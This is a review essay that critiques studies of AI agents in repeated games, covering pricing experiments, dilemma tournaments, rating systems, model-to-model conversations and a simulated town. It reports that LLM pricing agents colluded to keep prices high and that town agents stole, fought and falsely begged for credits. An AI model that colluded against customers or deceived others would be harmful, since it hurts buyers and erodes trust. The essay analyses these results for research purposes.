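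A high price may add little profit. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers settled at 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. If both charged exactly 2.31, the demand formula gives a collusion index of only about 0.14, compared with 0.9 for the DeepSeek pair at 1.80. So many customers stop buying at 2.31 that the sellers earn little more than they would by competing.

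### Who gains in a mixed market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four sellers in each market. Each seller ran on the cheapest current model from one of four companies, with reasoning set to a minimum. The sellers in a market either all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Each combination was run 20 times for 200 stages, and the outcome was the average over the last 50 stages. Lee decided against stopping runs early because behaviour in a pilot sometimes changed late, and did so more often for some models than for others.

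The table shows the collusion index for the model in each row, depending on which other model shared its market.

| | Only its own kind | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.95 | – | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.39 | – | 0.26 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | – |

Within each shared market, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, followed by Claude, Gemini and then GPT. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to keep prices high across the market, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and won more customers. When the two shared a market, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. The gap persisted because, after the first 30 stages, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by cutting its own price.

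But an agent's rank in a market is different from how much it earns. Claude earned 0.95 alongside Gemini, the highest figure in the table, but lost to DeepSeek when the two competed. Gemini finished behind Claude but still earned more than it did in a market with only other Gemini agents, so an owner of Gemini who wants profit should prefer the market with Claude. In the market with all four models, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 against 0.12.

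In its own markets, GPT's prices kept drifting and averaged 2.62. That is well above the four-seller monopoly price of 2.05, so GPT's negative score there doesn't indicate fierce competition. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. In the market with all four models, the average index is 0.02 over the last 50 stages and 0.15 over the last 100, so the result depends on the chosen window. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies replace them.

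### How long the long run takes

According to Frick, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about a million stages to start colluding. German petrol stations that use pricing software change their prices about once an hour, and at that rate a million stages would take 114 years, too long for the collusion to matter much to customers. One reason the agents learn so slowly is that a Q-learner with 15 possible prices has 3,375 table entries and changes only one at each stage.

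Frick tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to generalise across similar prices and maximises average profit instead of a discounted sum. It reached prices above the competitive level in about 50,000 stages, or nearly six years of hourly price changes. The average collusion index over 100 runs was about 0.3. To see whether punishments supported these prices, Frick made one agent undercut the other for a single stage. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In most of the others the gain was very small, typically a few hundredths of a percent, so agents had only a weak incentive to learn to undercut.

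A different algorithm in the same study reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 stages, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did, which would make it easy to exploit. An algorithm can therefore reach high prices quickly without those prices being stable. In a run that Frick examined in detail, prices could settle at two levels. The agents returned to the high price after a small price cut, but after a large one they moved to a price near the competitive level and stayed there.

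Language models start with knowledge of pricing and need far less time. If each stage lasted an hour, the 195 stages for the pair of patient agents in Keppo and colleagues' study would take about eight days.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that choose to adopt may also differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters, which makes the station more likely to adopt for reasons that should have little to do with its local market.

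Where two stations competed locally, margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 28% in a 2020 working paper. In the published version, markets with three stations show the same pattern, and stations with no local competitor gained nothing. If the software simply estimated demand better, a lone station or a single adopter should also have benefited, so these results are good evidence that the programs changed how the stations competed.

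The data are much less informative about the long run. According to Frick, the margins rose gradually over a couple of years. Two years of hourly changes are about 17,500 stages, roughly a third of what soft actor-critic needed and under 2% of what the Q-learners needed. The stations' software may have learned from past data, or it may work quite differently from the simulated programs. A few years of prices also can't show whether a market has settled. The programs in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model could keep prices high for years before prices fell to the competitive level, and until then the programs might look just like ones that collude forever. Higher margins don't show whether punishments sustain them, either. The data do directly measure how much stations earned during the years observed, which matters for drivers whether or not those prices would have lasted.

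In real markets, managers can also switch the software off. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people the option of using a Q-learning program that had already learned to collude through a win-stay, lose-shift strategy, while another 100 set prices without it. Everyone played five repeated pricing games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could delegate every decision to the program. By the fifth, they were highest among the people without the program, because some of the others had learned to undercut it or override its advice.

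## Contests among AI agents and the rules that stop them

The organiser of a contest has to name a winner, whereas a pricing experiment can report just an average price. The organiser must therefore decide when play stops and what counts at that moment. This stopping rule can change how the agents play if they know it, but otherwise it may only determine when somebody reads the scores.

### Contests with a stated chance of ending

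Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Every agent played every other. After each round, the match could end, with a probability given in the prompt, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. Strategies that scored above average then gained copies at the expense of weaker ones, and the new population played again, for five phases in all.

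Three of the tournaments used the same two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and differed only in the chance of ending.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average match without the cap | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 2% | 96% |

The continuation probability was 0.9 and 0.75 in the first two tournaments but 0.25 in the third. With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperation is 1/2, so Gemini's drop to 2% cooperation in the third fits the theory. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, became more forgiving when the continuation probability fell from 0.9 to 0.75. Its cooperation rate rose from 16% to 19% after the opponent had exploited it, and from 33% to 56% after it had exploited the opponent. At 0.25, its cooperation rate after being exploited was 17%, but that figure rests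 on about six decisions because so few matches reached a second round.

Gemini easily won the third tournament by number of copies, ending with 16 of the 24 places. A version of Tit for Tat that opens with a defection had the other eight, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Yet the two models' average scores per move were almost equal, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, presumably because Gemini's average includes the late phases, when only defectors remained. In the 25% tournament, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Rounding could produce this result, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call an equilibrium "sweet spot". Under their formula, a strategy with two copies keeps exactly two unless it scores about 12% above the average or 13% below it. They also ran each tournament only once.

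In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, in which the game either continued with a stated probability or lasted a stated number of rounds. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

| Expected rounds | People, random ending | People, known length | Models, random ending | Models, known length |
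|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

The first row describes the same game in two ways, since a continuation probability of zero means the game lasts exactly one round. People cooperated about equally often under both descriptions, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a probability. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning possible future rounds triggers cooperation even when there won't be any.

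But nearly all of that difference comes from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time under the first description and 38% of the time under the second. The other four models averaged 9% under both descriptions. When the expected length was four rounds, those four cooperated slightly less with a random ending (14%) than with a known one (18%), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also ran both kinds of game, one with 50 known rounds and one with a 5% chance of ending after each turn. They don't report results separately for each kind, so their experiment doesn't help settle the question.

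Newer models do cooperate more when a game is repeated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games in which cooperation is costly. In a single round, all but the oldest model almost always defected. With repetition, average payoffs rose to 59% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made little difference whether the continuation probability was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is consistent with the theory, because all three values are above the threshold for these payoffs, which is again 1/2. A value below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

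*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the 2025 tournaments on newer models, but it uses a different stopping rule. Zúñiga Bolívar asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. A population of 12 agents reproduced according to their scores until only one type was left. When the types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

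The initial mix of agents can matter as much as their strategies. In one version, where each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 24% of runs from an equal start, but in 60% of runs when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive.

Zúñiga Bolívar sees the same differences between companies as Payne and Alloui-Cros, with Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's model cooperative. But the headline figures, 77% aggressive takeovers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% cooperative ones for GPT-5.4 Mini, come from different conditions. In the condition that produced the 77%, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance.

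### Hidden and stated endings

Many experimenters fix the number of rounds and don't tell the models what it is. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a 2026 study of a small reasoning model, every game lasts 30 rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round. The fixed length makes the games easy to compare, though the experimenter has to judge the model's moves by the information it was given, which left the end open.

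Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrongly applied the benchmark for a game with a known end to their 15-stage prisoner's dilemma. The first release of their paper, in March 2026, described a random length with an upper limit that the models knew, which would have given backward induction a starting point. But the program never told the models about any limit.

A separate error had made cooperation appear to decline as the game went on. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, the model Kimi K2 used its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Cooperation seemed to fall to 76% when empty answers were included, but it stayed near 90% among real answers.

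*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect of knowing the end by keeping the maximum length fixed and changing only what the agents are told. In each period, two copies of the same model (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini) chose between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked the results as in the prisoner's dilemma, without numbers, and any attack ended the game. Every game lasted at most ten periods. Attacks ended 65% of the 80 games in which the models didn't know this limit, and all 80 in which they did. Claude Sonnet went from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in every game.

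When the models knew when the game would end, 60 of the 80 attacks came in the first period and only one in the tenth, and the models often explained their choice by reasoning backwards from period ten. In the version with a hidden end, "peaceful" means only that no attack occurred in ten periods. A longer run would probably have changed few of these results, since 51 of the 52 attacks in that version came in the first period.

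Models don't always carry backward induction this far. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play exactly ten rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9 and dropped to zero in round 10, so it applied only the first step of backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

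Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. But they may have just treated the last round like any other. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defect. If about 60% of them cooperated in round 9, these two rates alone would produce the 57% cooperation rate in the last round. Affonso ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

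Known endings led agents to attack at once in Chupilkin's game and to defect late in the other, which may be because the games have different rules. In Chupilkin's game, an agent that waits can suffer the worst result with no chance to retaliate. The victim of a surprise defection in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma has one bad round and can then defect too.

### Closing a trading contest

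The closing date of the Alpha Arena contest mainly determined when the organiser read the scores. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Late in October, DeepSeek led with about $22,900, and Qwen had about $20,850. By the close on 3 November, DeepSeek had lost 54% of its late-October balance and Qwen 41%, which left Qwen ahead with $12,231 to DeepSeek's $10,489.

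The six models traded in a large common market, where their orders were small compared with everyone else's, so each would have ended with about the same balance if the others had stayed out. All six could have gained, or all six could have lost. The contest was therefore closer to six separate trials than to a repeated game, and equilibrium between the models is barely relevant.

A change of leader is weak evidence about skill in such a race. Suppose two traders are equally good, and the gap between the logarithms of their balances moves randomly. The trader leading at the halfway point then finishes behind in one contest out of four. A single season therefore can't distinguish a better trader from one that happened to be ahead when the season ended. Longer contests or many separate ones would help if the models and market conditions stayed similar.

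A closing date can affect behaviour in a trading contest if the traders know it and aim for a high rank. A trader in second place near the end has a reason to gamble, because a further loss may not change its rank and a large gain would win the contest. A trader whose only goal is to make money doesn't have this reason to gamble.

### Ties in Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a much more direct fight. Two or more programs share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. The last program still running wins. Memory doesn't separate instructions from data, so a program can overwrite its opponent's code. A common attack plants an instruction that kills any process that executes it. Some programs copy themselves to many places, or search the memory for an opponent before attacking.

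Two programs might both run forever, so the organiser needs to limit the length of a fight. If the number of processes is also limited, an endless fight eventually enters a cycle, like any play between agents with finite memories, and from then on neither program can die. A referee could in principle wait for the cycle and declare a final tie, but that could take far too long. Fights therefore stop after a set number of steps and count as ties if both programs are still alive, although some would have ended in a win if they had continued.

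*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that also rewards speed. If N programs fight for T steps, there are N points in total, and the programs alive at each step share N/T of them. When two programs fight and both survive, each gets 1 point. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. If one dies just before the limit, the scores are almost equal but it still loses the fight, whereas a death one step after the limit would not count.

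The time limit affects which programs emerge even if none of them tracks time. Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify programs, and kept the ones that scored well. Surviving during a fight, which lasted 80,000 steps in their main tests, improved a program's score, but nothing that would happen afterwards affected it.

A separate program was first evolved against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these 294, 283 were beaten or tied by at least one evolved program, though about 21 of them were only tied. The evolved programs were also narrow specialists, each beating or tying only 28% of the human programs on average.

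In the main experiment, each new champion had to fight earlier champions as well. Over successive rounds, the champions performed better against human programs they had never met. One beat 80% of the 317 programs in the test set and tied with another 4%. Across 96 separate runs, the champions' results against these opponents also became more alike, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a universal attractor. However, the tendency is weak. It appears only when one combines many runs, and they estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They did not show that champions stay near the common behaviour once they get there.

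This process has no natural final round, and the latest champion is not necessarily the best. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Such cycles were common when each champion trained only against the one before it. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

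### Leagues that never close

Many leagues of AI agents accept new entrants and new matches indefinitely, so they rank the agents with running ratings. The best-known system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. If agents A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system predicts that A will score

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

against B, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is its actual score and K is a constant, often 32. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An agent therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than by beating a weak one. A lead of 50 points corresponds to an expected score of about 57%.

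A single number per agent can't represent a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If each pair meets equally often, expected rating gains and losses cancel out when all three agents have the same rating. The table gives the ratings at which they cancel out when one pair plays ten matches for every three that each of the other pairs plays, with an average rating of 1500.

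| Pair that plays most often | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| A and B | 1620 | 1380 | 1500 |
| B and C | 1500 | 1620 | 1380 |
| C and A | 1380 | 1500 | 1620 |

In the second row, the ratings predict that A will win eight of its ten matches against B and two of its three against C. It actually wins all ten and loses all three. The two extra wins against B offset the two missing wins against C, so A's rating doesn't change. A is rated 120 points above C even though it loses to C every time. Whoever sets the schedule can make any of the three agents rank first.

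The order of matches matters too. If the three pairs play in turn forever and K is 32, the ratings never settle. In the long run, the agent that has just lost is about 17 points behind the other two.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that their first Elo ratings depended on the order of the games. In the corrected version, they fit the ratings to all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for expected scores as Elo. The order of the games no longer affects the ratings, but the schedule still does, since this method gives exactly the ratings in the table for the cycle. Their schedule was fairly even, with each pair playing 10 to 18 games of each type.

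Their ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. In a bluffing game, some models gave blank answers, which handed the others easy wins and inflated those models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software treated many blanks as defections, which outscored cooperators, and the other models' ratings fell by 116 to 144 points. A rating that counts only who finished ahead is a poor measure in this game because a player who always defects can't lose a match and a player using Tit for Tat can't win one.

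Entering a second copy of an agent can change a league's ranking even when the schedule is balanced. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the three agents tie when each plays the others once. If somebody enters a second copy of B, A comes first with two wins in three matches because it beats both copies. Each B scores one and a half points, and C wins only one match.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to remove this effect. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, and each player's payoff is their agent's average margin against the other's. The equilibrium of this zero-sum game gives each agent a probability. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average result against an opponent drawn with these probabilities. In the cycle, A, B and C each have probability 1/3 and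 have equal ratings. If B enters twice, the two copies share its 1/3 probability, and no agent's rating changes.

The method needs reliable results for every pair, and small errors can have large effects. Suppose A beats B in 51% of matches, while C wins 10% of its matches against A and 40% against B. The equilibrium puts all the probability on A, so C's rating reflects only its poor record against A. If B instead won 51% of its matches against A, C's rating would reflect only its better record against B. And if a new agent beats everyone every time, all the others tie, however much they differ.

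Alpha-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, is closer to the learning dynamics behind sink equilibria. It models a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally one member tries another agent, which spreads to everyone with a probability that depends on its results. An agent's rating is the share of time the population spends using it. Alpha-Rank also gives A, B and C a third each, and it works for games that are not zero-sum.

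The method's result depends on the strength of selection, meaning how strongly the population favours successful agents. If selection is extremely strong, winning 51% of matches is as good as winning all of them, and agents outside the final cycle all get a rating of zero. With weaker selection, winning margins matter, but the ranking can change with the selection strength chosen. In games with several roles, the method must also consider every combination of agents, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of roles.

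Results depend on which agents take part, whatever the method. Tewolde and colleagues therefore report three measures for each model: its average payoff against all the others, its payoff after the population has shifted towards successful models, and its deviation rating, a recent successor to Elo for games that are not zero-sum. In a three-player game with a common pot, where the players could agree on binding payments, the small model Qwen3-30B came second of six when all the models were equally common, but second to last after less successful models had become rare.

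## Language models left to talk or live together

When researchers let two language models talk to each other, or put ten of them in a simulated town, there may be no payoff, whereas even a league that never closes has a score for each match. The observers then have to decide what counts as the outcome, and different choices can lead to very different conclusions.

### Claude talking to itself

In May 2025 Anthropic described 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, in which two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no assigned task. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% went through the same phases, starting with philosophy, moving on to mutual thanks, and ending in symbolic messages that used very few different words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within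 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in those tests.

The outcome here is the theme that the conversation drifts towards, since neither copy can win or lose. One proposed explanation for the drift is that each copy slightly strengthens the tendencies in the last message. If every turn strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This would explain why a mild liking for philosophy and gratitude could take over a whole conversation, but Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood. They also cite a simpler case of the same kind, in which a model that starts with a text and repeatedly paraphrases its own output ends up alternating between two versions.

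In Ko and Geiping's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations with itself contained far more remarks about the conversation than those of any other model they highlight. This differs from the behavior of Claude Opus 4, an earlier and larger model, but the difference may come partly from the set-up, because Ko and Geiping's models were debating assigned topics.

### When different models talk to each other

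Ko and Geiping chose 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In each debate, one agent received reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Seven models debated copies of themselves and other models for 20 turns. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns.

To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping used software that turns each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that responses with similar content and style get similar lists. They subtracted the average for each topic so that two responses wouldn't count as similar just because they shared a topic, such as zoos. A model's last response in a debate with itself marks where it tends to end up on that topic. Ko and Geiping call the region containing these endpoints the model's attractor.

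The main test of whether these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. For each model, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints around their centre. They treat a score above 1 as separation, and the eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all score below 2. For example, two of Grok's endpoints are on average further apart, in squared distance, than one of Grok's and one of Gemini's.

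Other checks do support the idea that models have recognisable habits. Selected debates ended in similar places when Ko and Geiping repeated them with different random seeds. The models still separated when neither agent had a side to defend, and the broad pattern held when different software was used to compare texts. But such habits don't amount to an attractor in the mathematical sense used for learning agents, which requires nearby behaviour to move into a set and stay there. Between the first turn and the last, a model's responses on different topics moved closer together for only three of the eight models and further apart for the other five.

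Debates between different models show who influences whom. Suppose a line runs from the place where model A ends up when debating itself to the place where model B does. Ko and Geiping measure how far along this line A ends up when it debates B:

pull on A = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are the two models' usual endpoints, and m is A's endpoint in the debate with B. A pull of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it went the whole way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and its partners moved towards it more than it moved towards them. The difference was about 0.5 with Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, and 0.26 with Grok, but only 0.04 with Qwen, which is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, at 0.67, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it is easily influenced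 in general.

Models can show a pull of about 0.5 without influencing each other. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three unrelated points with similar spreads are usually about equally far apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle. The third point is then level with the midpoint of the line between the other two, which gives a pull of 0.5, and its sideways distance from that line is 0.87 times the line's length. In the debates, the models' average pulls ranged from 0.27 to 0.67 and their average sideways distances from 0.73 to 0.89. This geometry is therefore enough to explain why most models ended up somewhere between the two usual endpoints, but not why Claude Haiku differed from its partners.

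Another language model rated each response in the debates for traits such as flattery and agreement. Models' comments about the conversation increased most when they debated Claude Haiku. This is better evidence of influence than the distances alone, because it identifies a habit that Claude Haiku already had and its partners picked up.

Ko and Geiping conclude that such conversations are partly predictable from how each model talks to itself. The two final responses in a mixed debate were on average 23.6% closer together than the two models' usual endpoints. The figure was 68% for the two GPT models, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping compare the models topic by topic, which keeps movements in different directions from cancelling out. Averaging each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them raises the overall figure to 44% and changes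 which model appears to have pulled the other more in 7 of the 17 comparisons.

An agent can also win a debate by persuading the other side. After each turn, the agents rated their own position from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle whichever side they had been given, and GPT sometimes came to favour a proposal it was supposed to oppose. Grok kept a strong position even when its responses became more similar to its partner's. An agent can therefore adopt its partner's style without changing its opinion, so the winner depends on which of the two is measured.

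### Whether 30 turns are enough

Thirty turns are enough to show that a pattern arises reliably, since 200 conversations are very unlikely to drift to the same theme by chance, but they give much less evidence of how long it lasts. Suppose every conversation reaches spiritual bliss at turn 20 and then has a 1% chance of leaving it for good at each turn. About 90% would still be there at turn 30 but only 6% at turn 300, so an observer who stopped at turn 30 could easily mistake a long phase for a final state.

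Ko and Geiping's debates have the same limitation. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and direct rebuttals fell by more than half. A single final response can't show whether these changes had stopped.

Longer conversations would help test whether cosmic gratitude is an attractor, and so would interrupting them. If someone inserted an unrelated question at turn 30 and the copies of Claude soon returned to cosmic gratitude, that would be good evidence that it is. If they kept discussing the new subject, that would suggest they had stayed on the old one only because nothing else had come up.

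Elapsed time is a poor substitute for either test. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes an exchange between AI agents that lasted at least nine days because they were never told to stop. The duration shows how long an operator may end up paying for agents to answer each other. But the agents could have sent a few dozen messages or many thousands in that time, and the duration alone doesn't show whether the exchange had settled into a pattern.

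### Five towns with the same rules

In a simulated society, agents can act as well as talk, and some of their actions are irreversible. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI put ten agents in a virtual town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents had over 120 tools, which let them move around, send messages, write blogs, pay each other and vote. They could also punch, steal and set buildings on fire. The researchers created five copies of the town with the same ten roles and rules. In four of them, one model ran all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. Each world was due to run for 15 days.

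The town had no overall goal, but its agents had to stay alive. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Every few days the agents could pitch their achievements to one another and vote on who deserved more credits. They could also give credits away or steal them.

A web page on the same experiment, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the crime counts in this table. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

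| World | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Votes on proposals | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favour | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | many, about 55% in favour | 360 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | few, mostly in favour | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | none | 12 |

Claude and Gemini tie for first on survival. On crime, Claude ranks first and Gemini last, while GPT-5-mini, whose agents all starved, ranks second. The mixed world lost seven of its ten agents but ranks first on activity. It had the most public posts, and its agents visited more of the buildings and used more of the tools than those in any other world. These totals include what agents did before they died.

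Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* states, "Any semblance of a functioning society broke down in all the worlds but one." This is a fair summary if a functioning society must be free of crime. By other standards, the Gemini world was functioning too, since all its agents survived, kept voting with some real disagreement, and added 12 articles to the constitution.

Claude's lead on good behaviour depends on which offences count, because the Claude world had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the record of who held how many credits. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world of agents begging for credits they didn't need, compared with 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the same false plea sent to five agents counts as five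 cases. Claude's 18 cases, along with 11 other flagged statements that were part of declared experiments on spreading false claims, came from only about six episodes.

### What the cut-off hides

Some of these outcomes are final, and others only describe the society when the run stopped. In Emergence World, only a vote by living agents can create a new one, so a society cannot recover once every agent is dead, just as no later move can undo stopping in the Big Match. The outcomes of the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds are therefore final. The ten agents in the Claude world survived for about two weeks, but, as with the winning condition in a safety game, no finite run could prove that they would never die out.

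The crime ranking is less robust. Gemini's total of 683 crimes is almost four times Grok's 183, mainly because Grok's agents died early and the Gemini world ran almost four times as long. Both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day, and crimes made up similar shares of the agents' actions, 5.3% in the Gemini world and 4.6% in the Grok world.

The daily records show how the ranking changed. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag every logged action that looked like a violation. The flags overcount violations because they include failed attempts and diary entries about earlier crimes, but they show the order of events.

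| Flags up to | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, fourth day | 0 | 131 | 47 | 315 | 19 |
| 6 April, ninth day | 0 | 399 | 205 | 414 | 23 |
| 14 April, last day recorded | 29 | 1,018 | 600 | 414 | 23 |

Grok's world was the most lawless of the five after four days and still was after nine. Gemini's overtook it on 7 April and was still getting worse at the end, with 124 flags on the last day, more than on any earlier day. At the bottom of the ranking, the Claude world's crime count passed the GPT-5-mini world's on 13 April, more than a week after the GPT-5-mini agents had died. Dead agents commit no more crimes, so a low total may reflect either good behaviour or a society that died out early.

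The same problem affects the mixed world. Its crime count rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could mean that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. Emergence AI reports that seven of the agents had died, which may be a simpler explanation. At least one death was not from starvation. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, apparently in the mixed world. By Akkil and colleagues' count, Mira and another agent, Flora, committed 216 of the 237 violations there. Voting out a persistent offender lowers a society's survival score, though some would consider it a success of its government.

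The three survivors tried to rebuild. They prepared a welcome letter and a protocol for a new member named Lux, and the town hall's records listed the proposal to create Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Akkil and colleagues list a statement about Lux among their confirmed cases of misinformation, although an agent that trusted those records would have had good reason to believe that Lux existed.

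Claude's 98% approval rate needs to be read with some care, because the voting rule could stop the count before every agent had voted. A proposal passed automatically once 70% of the agents supported it, and the proposer's support counted without a vote, so six more votes were enough. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so in many cases about three agents must never have voted, and nobody knows whether they would have objected. Emergence AI describes the pattern as rubber-stamping, which may well be right, since the prompt told agents not to vote for everything.

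### What the prompts and the energy rule contributed

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September 2026, says the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok world doesn't fit this explanation, because its agents were fighting within hours of the start and the language model flagged 51 of their actions on the first day.

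The instructions are a more likely source of those early fights. Besides energy, each agent needed "influence". The prompt listed several ways to get it, such as writing a good blog or asserting dominance by punching somebody, but also labeled violence as criminal. The role descriptions went further, instructing Anchor, the conflict mediator, to "manufacture productive conflict" and treat complacency as the enemy, using physical confrontations among other methods. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to take what it could. In the Grok world, the reported violence began when Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back, shouting about punching the complacency out.

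Theft was useful because credits bought energy, and a thief could take up to ten credits at once, more than three times what each agent had at the start. The prompt described stealing as illegal and risky but named the tool for doing it. The town's five founding articles did not prohibit violence, theft or arson. The warnings were elsewhere in the prompt and in the tool descriptions.

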